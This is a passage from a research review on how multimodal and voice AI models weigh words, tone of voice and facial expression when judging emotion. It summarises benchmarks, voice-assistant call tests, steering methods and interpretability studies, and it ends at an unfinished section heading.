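Neither Gemini nor the average open model gained more than about a point on tasks that are usually solvable from the words alone. The large gains on other tasks show that Gemini 3.1 Pro used much more than the transcript, but not how well it reads emotion, because the first row also includes tasks such as counting speakers.

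Training can make open models better at recognizing stress and pitch patterns in speech. Peng and colleagues trained part of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 219 hours of recordings, and its accuracy on these patterns rose from 34.0% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on tasks about the words barely changed. The model's original score was therefore below what its design allows.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse with a subtler cue. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) had a synthetic voice read four versions of each of 353 questions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated tone. They asked eight models to ignore the content and label the voice neutral or frustrated. When a frustrated voice read neutral words, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled it correctly in 1.1% of clips, and no model exceeded 3.1%.

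The same models usually detected strong emotion. Seven of the eight detected anger in 73% to 100% of clips in which actors spoke neutral sentences very angrily. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected it in 75.0%. The synthetic frustration was much milder than this anger. Ten human listeners labeled 56% of the frustrated clips as frustrated, but also 25% of the neutral ones. Overall, they were right 65.3% of the time. On the same clips, every model scored between 48% and 50%, no better than chance. LISTEN's neutral sentences were also spoken by actors, so its scores may overstate how well models detect the milder emotions of ordinary conversation.

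The words influenced the models' judgements of the voice much more than the tone did. Luo and colleagues told the models to judge only the tone, but frustrated wording still raised the share of clips they called frustrated by 41 to 75 percentage points. When the wording was frustrated, a frustrated tone added roughly one to six points. This effect was small, but in every model it was larger than the effect of a frustrated tone alone.

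Sarcasm may also depend on words and tone together. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested sarcasm detection with the transcript, the sound or a filtered soundtrack that kept the melody of speech but not the words. Adding sound to the transcript raised F1, a score lowered by both missed sarcasm and false alarms, by 1.0 to 6.8 points. With the filtered soundtrack alone, the model Omni 3.0 scored only 22.2% in English and 14.3% in Chinese, because it hardly ever answered "sarcastic". The sound seems to have helped mainly in combination with the words, as expected if sarcasm depends on both. But the low scores may also partly reflect the strange input, since most models aren't trained on anything like filtered speech.

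### What voice assistants do with what they hear

A model that can name an emotion may still fail to take it into account. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested this in June on four systems that hold live spoken conversations: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and the Plus and Flash versions of Qwen3.5 Omni Realtime. Each system played a person taking or making a call:

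- An emergency dispatcher calls back someone who is crying but insists that everything is fine.
- A bank employee asks a frightened customer to confirm a transfer of $8,400.
- A recruiter asks someone to volunteer, and the person agrees sarcastically.

All four systems ended the call with the crying person in all five attempts, and all four enrolled the sarcastic volunteer every time. They approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 attempts. Their actions were almost identical when the caller sounded calm or sincere.

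The researchers then played each system the opening of a call and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Three of the four systems recognised the emotion reliably, but Qwen3.5 Omni Flash called both the calm and the frightened customer frightened in all 20 attempts. A text model given only the words rarely named any of these emotions, so the three successful systems must have heard them in the voice. This is much better evidence that models can hear an emotion and disregard it than DEAF's sensitivity score is. However, the experiment has only three scenarios, and the 20 attempts at each question all used the same clip.

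An explicit instruction helped in one scenario. When Bartelds and colleagues told the systems not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the customer sounded pressured, Gemini escalated the frightened call in all five attempts, GPT Realtime 2 and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus in four each, and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash in two. A similar instruction made almost no difference for the crying caller. The systems mentioned the distress more often but still ended the call in 19 of 20 attempts.

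In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) ran a much broader test in September, with 28 systems and 183 scenarios from fields such as banking, healthcare and emergency services. In each scenario, the words stay the same, but a change in the sound changes the correct action. The sound may be an emotional voice, a second speaker or a beeping medical monitor.

Mangla compared each system's score from the recording with its own score from the transcript. The same comparison for a pipeline that transcribes the call and never hears it served as a control:

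gain from hearing = (system with sound − system with transcript) − (pipeline with sound − pipeline with transcript)

The pipeline's difference was only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 had a gain clearly above zero. Only one of the seven live conversation systems, an older Gemini 2.5 model, had such a gain. The median score of all 28 systems on calls with a relevant sound was 0.34, the same as the pipeline's.

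The four leading systems (MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Omni) responded well to obvious alarm. After recognising panic, gasping or grief, they followed the words rather than the voice 6% of the time, compared with 52% for quieter states such as confusion, resignation and sarcasm. In one call, an elderly person says "I'm alright, dear" in a slurred voice. All four systems identified the slurring but carried on with a routine check-in instead of arranging a welfare check.

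Some of these failures may reflect uncertainty about what to do. The four leading systems gained 0.33 from hearing an emotional voice when the instructions specified how it should change the action, and nothing when they didn't. People seemed to need less guidance. About 20 volunteers who never saw the written rules scored 0.61 on the calls they answered, though Mangla had told them that the voice would reveal the right action.

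Most of the recordings were synthetic, and people had rated only about a fifth of the clips before Mangla included them. A Gemini model approved the rest, although it agreed with human raters on only a third of the clips both judged. Still, the volunteers identified the intended cue in 82% of the synthetic clips that contained one, so most of the cues were audible.

Models did much better with a written description of the caller's voice. On emotional calls, Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly 40% of the time without a stated rule and 83% of the time with both the rule and a description. A text-only model that received the description but no sound scored 0.76, while no audio system scored above 0.57 without such help. The descriptions came from the instructions used to generate the voices, so they were more reliable than anything a model could have written after listening. When Gemini 3.7 Flash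 had to describe the caller itself before acting, it often understated the emotion, for example by calling a sobbing caller "stressed and weary", and its decisions hardly improved.

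## Which cue wins when the face disagrees with the voice or the words?

*Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clip in which a man's face and voice conflict. He speaks calmly about his wife, who has amnesia and no longer recognises him, but his face shows grief. Emotion-LLaMA, a model trained to explain emotions, followed the calm voice and missed the sorrow. Testers need some way of deciding what the man feels before they can call that an error.

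### How testers decide which channel is right

Testers usually collect several emotion labels for each clip, based on the transcript alone, the sound alone, the muted video alone and the whole clip. If the muted-video label matches the whole-clip label but the sound label does not, they treat the face as right and the voice as misleading.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,000 English clips this way for *EmoMM*, a benchmark published in May. Five annotators labelled all the transcripts, then all the audio recordings, then all the silent videos, so that their judgement of one channel would not influence the next. They agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The clips and their whole-clip labels came from an existing dataset, CMU-MOSI. Another 2,000 clips came from a Chinese dataset, CH-SIMS v2.0, which already had a label for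 each channel.

Testers take the whole-clip label as the truth because the annotator who gave it had the most evidence and could use one cue to interpret another. But the label is still an observer's opinion, and these datasets, unlike the empathic accuracy studies, don't include the speakers' own reports of what they felt. A speaker who hides a feeling well will mislead the annotators too. Annotators may also rely on words out of habit, and a model that relies on words will then look accurate.

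The channel that best matches the whole-clip label also differs between the two halves of EmoMM. Sun and colleagues measured how closely labels agreed on a five-step scale from negative to positive. An agreement score of 1 means the labels are identical.

| Agreement with the whole-clip label | Transcript | Voice | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| English clips | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Chinese clips | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

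A model that always followed the words would therefore do better on the English clips than on the Chinese ones. The difference could be due to the languages, the type of clip or the annotators.

### CA-MER: the voice beats the face

Han and colleagues built their benchmark, CA-MER, in August 2025 from film and television clips. GPT-4o labeled the video frames, an audio version of GPT-4o labeled the sound, and a version of Emotion-LLaMA labeled the whole clip. Three people then checked the labels. The benchmark has 500 clips in which only the face matches the whole-clip label, 500 in which only the voice does, and 500 in which all the labels agree.

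Models described the person's emotions in their own words. Each score below is the average of two measures: the share of the model's answers that were correct, and the share of the correct emotions that the model named.

| Model | Input besides text | Face right | Voice right | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Sound | 26.0 | 43.8 | 43.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Video | 41.4 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| Chat-UniVi | Video | 42.9 | 39.3 | 48.2 |
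| VITA-1.5 | Both | 48.0 | 52.8 | 54.8 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | Both | 49.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |

The two models that received both sound and video did better when the voice was right, and Han and colleagues conclude that such models rely too much on audio. The problem seems milder when recall and precision are considered separately. Emotion-LLaMA named 51.5% of the correct emotions when the face was right and 51.6% when the voice was right, so it picked up the facial emotion about as often as the vocal one. But it added more wrong emotions when the face was right. Only 47.7% of the emotions it named were then correct, compared with 59.9% when the voice was right.

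The "voice" in this test also includes the words. In one published example, a woman smiles while making a sarcastic remark in an irritated tone, and both her words and her tone point to anger. In another, a person is smiling by the end, but the line "It's not working, is it" fits the doubtful tone. If these examples are typical, the face often conflicted with both the tone and the words.

The labels have weaknesses as well. GPT-4o's description of one face refers to the subtitles on the screen, so its visual labels did not always come from the face alone. Emotion-LLaMA also helped produce the labels it was later tested against. If the version used for labelling favoured voices, it would have put some clips in the wrong group, and the human checkers may have missed some of them.

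Han and colleagues attribute Emotion-LLaMA's preference for sound partly to its input format. The model receives 256 visual tokens and only one audio token, but the audio token received far more attention than any visual token. They also trained versions with extra copies of the audio token, which added no new information. With 256 copies, the preference reversed, and the model did better when the face was right than when the voice was right.

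### MoSEAR: separate experts and shifted attention

The team's remedy, MoSEAR, has two parts. The first adds three small trainable networks, called experts, to the model. One processes visual tokens, another sound and text, and the third everything. A gate sets the visual expert's weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and gives the rest to the sound-and-text expert, so training cannot push either weight close to zero.

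The second part works while the model is answering. Each layer of the network has several attention heads, which set how strongly one token draws on others. MoSEAR compares the attention on audio tokens with the attention on visual tokens. If a layer as a whole gives more to audio, the method finds the heads with a higher audio-to-video ratio than the layer and moves some of their attention to the visual tokens:

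amount moved = (A − cV) / (1 + c)

A and V are the head's attention to audio and video, and c is the ratio of audio to video attention for the whole layer. For a head with A = 0.6 and V = 0.2 in a layer where c = 1.5, the method moves 0.12 from audio to video. The head ends up with A = 0.48 and V = 0.32, which matches the layer's ratio.

| Version | Face right | Voice right | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|
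| Emotion-LLaMA | 49.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| With shifted attention | 52.3 | 56.1 | 62.1 |
| With experts | 53.9 | 59.6 | 66.6 |
| With both (MoSEAR) | 56.4 | 60.3 | 66.8 |

Shifting attention mainly helped when the face was right, and it did not lower scores elsewhere. A cruder method that boosts visual tokens in every head gained 2.5 points when the face was right but lost 1.8 when the voice was right. MoSEAR's experts produced most of the total gain, including five points on clips without any conflict, so much of its advantage is better emotion recognition in general. Part of that may come from training one model on two tasks, whereas Emotion-LLaMA used a separate model for each. On EMER, an ordinary test of emotion reasoning, MoSEAR scored 60.6 and Emotion-LLaMA 51.5.

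Human raters saw the least improvement on clips where the face was right, which also had the lowest scores to begin with. Three people rated the two models' answers on 100 clips from each group, on a scale from 1 to 10. MoSEAR raised the average from 5.65 to 6.00 when the face was right, from 6.39 to 7.16 when the voice was right, and from 6.83 to 7.61 when all channels agreed. By this measure, the gap between face and voice grew from 0.74 to 1.16 points.

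### EmoMM: words first, faces last

Sun and colleagues separated the words from the voice, which CA-MER does not do. In some EmoMM clips, every channel agrees with the whole-clip label, while in others at least one conflicts with it. EmoMM also includes versions of both kinds with one channel removed. The omni models they analysed favoured the transcript most, followed by the voice and then the face.

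The clearest evidence comes from clips with one channel removed, where the remaining two disagree and only one is right. The model's answer matched the transcript 80.6% of the time when the transcript was right, and matched the face 57.8% of the time when the face was right. The face had less influence, and some of the answers that matched it may have been correct by chance, since the only options at this level are positive, neutral and negative.

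Sun and colleagues also report a "Video Contribution Collapse", in which video's share of the credit for accuracy, measured with Shapley values, fell from 33.3% on clips where the channels agree to 20.8% on clips where they conflict. The labels may explain part of this fall. A model that correctly reads a smile gets no credit if the label for the whole clip is negative, and in the English clips the face matches that label less often than the voice or the words do. Even a model that saw only the silent video, and so had no competing cue, lost 16.0 points on the conflicting clips, compared with 10.4 for the transcript alone and 9.8 for the sound alone.

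Background clutter in the video accounts for some of the rest. Adding video to the sound and transcript of conflicting clips lowered accuracy. When the team masked everything except the person, adding video raised accuracy instead, so the model could get something useful from the person on screen.

### Steering the model towards the reliable channel

The team's steering method, CHASE, leaves the model unchanged and adds a small network called a router. In the middle and later layers, the router estimates the probability p that the channels conflict and how far to trust each one. If p is above 0.7, CHASE picks the four attention heads whose preferences differ most from the router's and adjusts them:

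new share = (1 − 0.6p) × old share + 0.6p × trust

Suppose a head gives the face a share of 0.10, the router's trust score for the face is 0.50, and p is 0.9. The new share is 0.46 × 0.10 + 0.54 × 0.50, or about 0.32. CHASE also strengthens attention to the most informative parts of the picture.

| Accuracy on five classes | All agree | Conflict | One channel missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.1 | 46.5 | 43.3 |
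| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with CHASE | 53.2 | 51.3 | 49.3 |
| VITA-1.5 | 53.1 | 47.8 | 42.8 |
| VITA-1.5 with CHASE | 53.8 | 53.0 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.9 | 56.2 | 56.1 |

CHASE raised accuracy by about five points on conflicting clips and hardly changed it on the other clips with full input. Random steering lowered Qwen's accuracy on conflicting clips to 45.6%, so the router had learned something useful. But it trained on 70% of the same benchmark, using whole-clip labels, and may only have learned which channel tends to match those labels in each dataset. Only a test on a third dataset would show whether it can recognise a reliable channel in unfamiliar clips.

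Despite the small gain on agreeing clips, Qwen's macro F1 on them fell from 44.3 to 39.6. Macro F1 gives each of the five classes equal weight, so the model must have become worse at some of them. Gemini 3 Pro beat both steered models without steering, and it lost only 3.6 points when the channels conflicted.

### Hidden emotions

A person's face, voice and words can conflict even when the person is hiding nothing, and a frightened person who controls both face and voice may show no conflict. In November 2026, Wang and Zhou proposed a benchmark that would separately label the emotion a person shows, the emotion the person feels, and whether the person is concealing it. They have not yet built the dataset or tested a model, so the proposal is not evidence of what current models can do.

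Its main contribution is a stricter rule for the labels. Wang and Zhou want the felt emotion to come from participants' own reports or from the design of the experiment, such as showing people a horror film while they keep a straight face. Editing a sad face in an existing clip to look neutral can test how a model handles conflicting cues, but the clip still doesn't show someone who hid their sadness. They also suggest comparing a person's behaviour before, during and after the key moment, because a face that looks neutral to a stranger may be unusual for that person.

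CA-MER and EmoMM do not meet this standard, since both use an observer's or a model's judgment of the whole clip as the correct answer. A high score on either would show that a model agrees with observers about mixed signals, but not that it can detect a feeling observers miss.

Models also have trouble with hidden emotions in writing, where poor vision can't be the cause. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on written situations, and all nine did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones. GPT-5's score fell from 66.9 to 57.6 in Chinese and from 60.3 to 31.9 in English. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models inferred that the colleague felt wronged, but the expected answer was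 dislike or dissatisfaction.

### Can models tell who is lying in a group?

Games avoid the labelling problem because the rules establish what each player knows. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of *One Night Ultimate Werewolf*, in which some players hold secret roles and lie to protect them. A statement counts as false if it contradicts what the speaker knew at that moment, as when a werewolf claims to be a villager. Questions, guesses and opinions are labelled neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the labels from the game records, and human checkers agreed with 96.6% of the labels in a sample.

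The team tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because 84.5% of the 819 statements in one of the two collections are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would score higher than any model did. Of the about 127 statements that are true or false claims, GPT-4o classified 27.6% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 26.0%, while random guessing among the three labels would get about a third. Llama-3-8B classified 68.5% correctly but identified none of the lies.

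Kang and colleagues varied the input for GPT-4o-mini.

| Input | All statements | True and false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript with earlier conversation | 66.3 | 39.4 |
| Transcript without earlier conversation | 72.2 | 13.4 |
| Transcript and one video frame | 69.4 | 38.6 |
| Transcript and three frames | 68.9 | 35.4 |
| Transcript with face, body and voice | 54.8 | 15.0 |

The earlier conversation mattered most. Without it, the number of correctly classified claims fell from 50 to 17. Adding one frame raised overall accuracy, but the model classified one fewer claim correctly, so it had improved only at recognising neutral statements. The results for true and false claims do not support the team's view that the rise in overall scores confirms the task needs visual cues. In Kang and colleagues' first version of the study, adding one frame lowered accuracy on such claims from 37.4%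 to 29.3% in videos of more experienced players.

GPT-4o-mini did worst with all the channels together. This doesn't necessarily mean it missed signs of lying, since good players may give little away, and nobody tested how well people judge these claims from the faces and voices. The models on IntentBench also got no better at spotting lies with the clips, and people in the psychological experiments did little better than chance at detecting concealed reactions. Remembering who claimed what may be more useful for catching lies in this game. When GPT-4o-mini kept written notes on each player's knowledge and claims, it classified 41.7% of the true and false claims correctly, but this was only three more claims than before.

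### Does text always win?

Text wins most often, and the order of the other channels depends on the model and the material. In tests of speech without faces, *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* found that six models followed the words in an average of 78% of items where the words and voice disagreed, though the models differed significantly. Results on LISTEN's sarcastic clips were similar. *EmAvatar* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni recognised emotions better from text alone than from sound or video alone, but best from all three together.

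Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio and Video Mislead*, show how much sound and video can matter when the words stay the same. They gave three omni models the transcript of a remark and the conversation before it, along with either the original sound and video or replacements from an unrelated dialogue. The clips came from *Friends* (MELD) and a collection of two-person conversations (IEMOCAP). The table shows how each replacement changed accuracy, in percentage points.

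| Model and collection | Unrelated sound | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MELD | −3.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, IEMOCAP | −3.8 | −0.8 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5, MELD | −1.9 | −3.5 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5, IEMOCAP | −4.1 | −2.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, MELD | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, IEMOCAP | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Unrelated sound hurt performance more than unrelated video in five of the six cases. The exception was Baichuan on *Friends*, where unrelated video hurt more. The models also differed in how much they relied on the text. When both sound and video were unrelated, Qwen changed 19% of its answers on *Friends* and Baichuan changed 42%.

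These changes do not reflect tone of voice alone, because the unrelated recordings also contained different words. But the emotion in the recordings did seem to matter, since Qwen's accuracy on *Friends* was 7.6 points lower when the unrelated sound came from a remark with a different emotion label than when the two labels matched.

A channel can also easily mislead a model without helping it much. Adding the real sound to the transcript raised accuracy in all six cases, four of them by more than chance would explain, while adding the real video raised it in only two. For Baichuan on *Friends*, adding real video to the transcript raised accuracy by 0.3 points, but with unrelated video, accuracy was 7.6 points lower than with sound and transcript alone.

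## What happens to sight and sound inside the network?

When an omni model calls a sarcastic speaker pleased, the audio encoder may have discarded the tone of voice, or the tone may have reached the language model without affecting the answer. A better encoder would help only in the first case. The answer alone does not show which case applies, but researchers can investigate this in open models, where they can inspect and change the numbers inside the network.

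### Three tools for looking inside

A language model processes its tokens in a stack of layers. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni has 36. Each layer updates the list of numbers that represents each token, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. After the final layer, the list for the last token determines the next word of the answer.

Attention weights control this mixing. For each token, the model assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the model is about to answer whether the woman in the office is pleased. For the last token, it might assign a total weight of 0.70 to the question, 0.25 to the video and 0.05 to the sound. Researchers can average these weights over many clips to see which input the model draws on most in each layer. They can't tell from the weights what information the model takes from an input or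 whether that information affects the answer.

A model normally converts only its final layer's numbers for a token into a score for each word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. If "keyboard" gets the highest score for an audio token from a moment of typing, that layer contains information about the keyboard. But a layer could represent a flat tone of voice without any single word scoring highly, so the lens can miss information.

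Attention knockout tests whether a connection matters. Researchers set chosen attention weights to zero, such as those from the answer to the sound, and measure the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

Δp = (p_knockout − p_base) / p_base

If the probability of "annoyed" falls from 0.80 to 0.60, Δp is −0.25, so the connection mattered. A value near zero means the model didn't need the connection, perhaps because the same information arrived by another route. Information can easily bypass a block in a single layer, so researchers usually block several neighbouring layers at once.

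### Captions for mismatched clips

In April 2026, Selvakumar and colleagues applied all three tools to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. The model's captions of clips with mismatched soundtracks missed most of the real sounds, even though many of them appeared in the decoded audio tokens. Two other models had a similar gap (see table).

| Model | Captions of mismatched clips | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
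| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 23.0 | 61.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 22.1 | 75.4 |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 34.1 | 59.9 |

The lens score counts how many of the real sounds appear among the decoded words, while the caption score also penalises invented sounds. In one scoring example, a caption received 0.25 because it correctly mentioned a drill but missed the music and a man speaking, and added birdsong, rustling and a sigh. Invented sounds therefore account for some of the gap between the two columns. But the team also found clips where the caption omitted the right sound and the decoded words included it.

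The lens found the sources of sounds, such as drills and horses, more consistently than actions such as typing. It rarely found qualities of a sound, such as whether music was light or rock. Tone of voice is also a quality of a sound, so these results are weaker evidence that the network retains tone than that it retains a sound's source.

While writing captions, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the sound 40% to 50% of its attention in the earliest layers and almost none after that. Its attention to video rose to between 20% and 40% in layers 15 to 30. To test whether this pattern affected the model's output, researchers asked it to describe only what it heard and blocked its access to the sound or the video in nine neighbouring layers at a time. The table shows the approximate effect on how well the descriptions matched the real sound, relative to the score without blocking.

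| Clips | Sound blocked | Video blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Matching soundtrack | 10% worse | 10% worse |
| Mismatched soundtrack | up to 50% worse | about 50% better |

Blocking the video in the last layers made descriptions of mismatched clips nearly as good as those of matching clips. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the video interferes with the sound in those layers.

Blocking the video may, however, also increase attention to the sound, because the remaining attention weights must still add up to 1. That could improve the descriptions even if the picture had not been misleading. When picture and sound matched, Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions got worse without the video, which suggests that the content of the picture did matter. But MiniCPM-o 2.6 described the sound better without the video even on matching clips, and extra attention to the sound would explain this more easily than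 interference from the picture would.

The bias towards pictures may come from training. Selvakumar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that cannot process sound, the same videos and the words that Qwen2.5-Omni had already written. For 85% of the tokens describing sounds, the token Qwen2.5-Omni chose was among Qwen2.5-VL's top three predictions. In one clip, a helicopter flies over a city while the soundtrack contains a crying baby and a child talking. Qwen2.5-Omni's description included the "clear and distinct" sound of the helicopter, much as a model with only the picture would have predicted. The description also included a child speaking, which Qwen2.5-VL did not predict. The comparison probably overstates how similar the models are, because the words already written often make the next one easy to predict.

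### Multiple-choice questions about speakers

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same 3-billion-parameter model in *From Senses to Decisions* (June 2026). They used AV-SpeakerBench, a set of four-option questions about people talking in videos. One question is what a man in a blue shirt says just before he puts on a red jacket.

Attention to video also rose in the late layers, with a sharp jump at layer 31, but most of it went to a few visual tokens, usually the first one in a frame. These tokens had unusually large internal values, in the same positions as a system prompt token known to attract attention without carrying useful information. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. To check whether the video contributed anything useful at this stage, the team blocked attention to it from layer 31 to the end.

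| What the team blocked in layers 31 to 35 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.24 |
| Video, for the answer token only | 42.24 |
| Video, for all text tokens | 42.31 |
| Video and sound, for all text tokens | 42.52 |

The differences are too small to suggest a real improvement, but they show that the model did not need access to the video or sound in these layers. Earlier layers had already moved the useful information elsewhere.

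Knockouts in other layers showed that information from the video and sound passed into the tokens of the question and its options in the middle layers. In later layers, it passed from those tokens to the last token, where the model chose its answer. Blocking the direct path from the video or sound to the last token had almost no effect. Information probably takes this route partly because the question comes after the clip. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the question's tokens can collect evidence from the whole clip.

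The model used both sound and picture to answer questions about what someone said, but relied mainly on the picture for questions about who spoke most quietly, or about pitch and speed. Suharitdamrong and colleagues attribute this to the model having to find the person described in each option, such as "the man with glasses". That is plausible, but comparing how loudly people speak also requires the sound. If blocking the sound makes little difference, the model may have been guessing from the picture.

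Guessing could affect the other results too. The team ran the knockouts only on questions the model had answered correctly, but random guessing would score 25% on this test. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have known about 23% of the answers and guessed another 19% correctly. Nearly half of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and blocking useful evidence would have little effect on those.

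The team also deleted the video and sound tokens after layer 26 and most of the question's tokens after layer 29. Accuracy on 1,047 questions from WorldSense hardly changed, going from 45.75% to 46.23%. On the 93 questions in the three emotion categories, the number of correct answers rose from 52 to 53. This suggests that evidence about emotion also leaves the video and sound tokens before the last layers, though 93 questions are too few to rule out a modest loss. The result doesn't show how much of the evidence came from faces or voices.

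### Does the task explain the disagreement?

Both teams used the same model, so the model can't explain the difference. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that late attention to video during captioning may also go to attention sinks, though they acknowledge that captioning may use different routes. Sinks alone can't easily explain why blocking the video changed the captions so much, but they could explain part of the change if the block freed attention that then went to the sound.

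The difference between the tasks is a plausible explanation. A multiple-choice question names the relevant people and events, so the model can collect the evidence it needs while processing the question. The prompt "Describe what you hear" gives it much less guidance. A multiple-choice answer is also just one letter, whereas a caption contains many words, and the model may need to go back to the clip for each new detail.

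However, the two studies also used different clips. The largest late effects in the April study came from clips with mismatched soundtracks, while the June study used only clips with their own sound. On matching clips, the April knockouts had much smaller effects, closer to the June result. The nine-layer window in the April tests also sometimes included layers before 31, where the June study did not apply its block.

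*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, an October study of Qwen2-Audio-7B, provides the best evidence that the form of the answer matters. The model received recordings along with written claims that misstated the speaker's emotion or sex. On multiple-choice questions, it still followed the false claim 98% of the time when the answer's direct access to the claim was blocked, the same as without blocking. When the model described the speaker in its own words, blocking every new word's access to the claim in the middle layers reduced the share of descriptions that repeated the claim from 100% to 38% for emotion and to 43% for sex. Each test had only about 30 items, however.

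The researchers think the model had copied the false claim into the question and options before it reached the answer. This matches the route through the question that Suharitdamrong and colleagues found. The October team's results don't fully support its conclusion that the method works only on free-form answers. Under multiple-choice scoring, blocking every token after the claim raised accuracy on emotion from 0% to 53%, but it lowered accuracy from 100% to 37% when the claim and the voice agreed. The number of tokens that can pass information along therefore seems to matter more than the answer format.

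The April and June studies probably disagree partly because they used different tasks, but no one has tested this directly. To do so, researchers would have to use the same mismatched clips for captions and multiple-choice questions, and block the same layers in both tasks.

### An index of attention to text

Before these studies, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, had proposed a way to measure text dominance from attention alone. Their August 2025 Modality Dominance Index compares the average attention that a text token receives with the average for a token of another kind:

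MDI = (A_text / N_text) / (A_other / N_other)

A is the total attention given to one kind of input, and N is the number of tokens in that input. An index of 1 means that text and non-text tokens receive equal attention on average, and a higher index means that text tokens receive more. In the last two layers, the index was 33.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about pictures and 157.5 for VideoLLaMA3-7B on videos.

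The video received 51% of the attention, although an index of 157.5 sounds as if the model almost ignored it. The index is that high mainly because there were far more video tokens than text tokens. The questions averaged about 15 text tokens, which shared 49% of the attention, or about 3.2% each. The videos averaged more than 2,300 tokens, which received about 0.02% each.

Wu and colleagues showed that the index depends strongly on the number of tokens. When they repeated the same audio tokens ten times for Qwen2-Audio, the index in the last layers rose from 1.16 to 8.70, although the repetition added no new information. They also removed 90% of the visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the index fell from 15.6 to about 3.5 whether they kept the most informative tokens or a random selection. Accuracy was 33.7% with the informative tokens and 30.3% with the random ones, so the model could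 use the picture better or worse with nearly the same index.

The index can also be high when the picture matters most. Wu and colleagues grouped questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B by their index and tested the model with and without the pictures. In the group with the highest index, accuracy was 30% with the pictures and 10% without them. In the group with the lowest, it was 15% with them and 20% without. The researchers take this as a sign that the model pays too little attention to pictures when it needs them most. But in the highest-index group, the model lost two thirds of its correct answers without the pictures, so it was clearly using them, even though it paid little attention to each visual token.

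The June results weaken conclusions drawn from attention for a related reason. Late attention to video may go to sinks, which can make a model seem to use video when it doesn't. Information that the model has already copied from the video may also affect the answer through the question's tokens, so the model can seem to rely on text when the text tokens are carrying visual evidence. Wu and colleagues call their own index a diagnostic statistic, not a causal measure of importance.

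Attention may reveal little about a model's behaviour. On emotional speech, the index for Qwen2-Audio was 1.16 in the last layers, close to equal attention per token. Yet in the October study, the same model followed the text in 98.7% of conflicts about emotional tone. The two studies used different recordings and questions, but together they show that a model with nearly balanced attention can still strongly favour the text in its answers.

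### Text and audio circuits

Researchers can go beyond attention by looking for a circuit, a set of components that accounts for most of the network's performance on a task. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) looked for text and audio circuits in Qwen2-Audio-7B and Ultravox v0.6. They adapted sentences from Billa's test of literal speech and had a synthetic voice read them. In one mismatched pair, the voice says that closed stations appear in a normal font, while the written version has "open" instead of "closed".

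The team changed one detail at a time and estimated which attention heads and neurons most affected the answer. They then kept only the most important components and found that 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox were enough to do most of the task.

The circuits that processed the spoken and written sentences shared almost no components in Qwen2-Audio but overlapped considerably in Ultravox. In both models, swapping these parts between the speech and text circuits reduced performance to near chance, so they had different functions. The circuits overlapped much more in processing the question and producing the answer, and swapping those parts reduced performance only slightly.

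The team disabled each circuit in turn to see how the circuits interact, and had each model choose between two options, one supported by the recording and the other by the text. The table shows how often each model chose the option supported by the recording, averaged over four kinds of changed detail.

| Model | Intact | Text circuit disabled | Audio circuit disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
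| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 39% | 78% | 22% | 49% |
| Ultravox v0.6 | 28% | 90% | 3% | 40% |

With the text circuit disabled, both models usually followed the recording, so they still had the necessary information from the audio. Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. The results are consistent with that but don't prove it. When a model chooses between two answers, text evidence could outweigh audio evidence without weakening it, and disabling the text circuit would still lead the model to choose the audio answer. To demonstrate suppression, researchers would have to show that the audio signal itself becomes weaker when the conflicting text is present.

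### A repair that did not replicate

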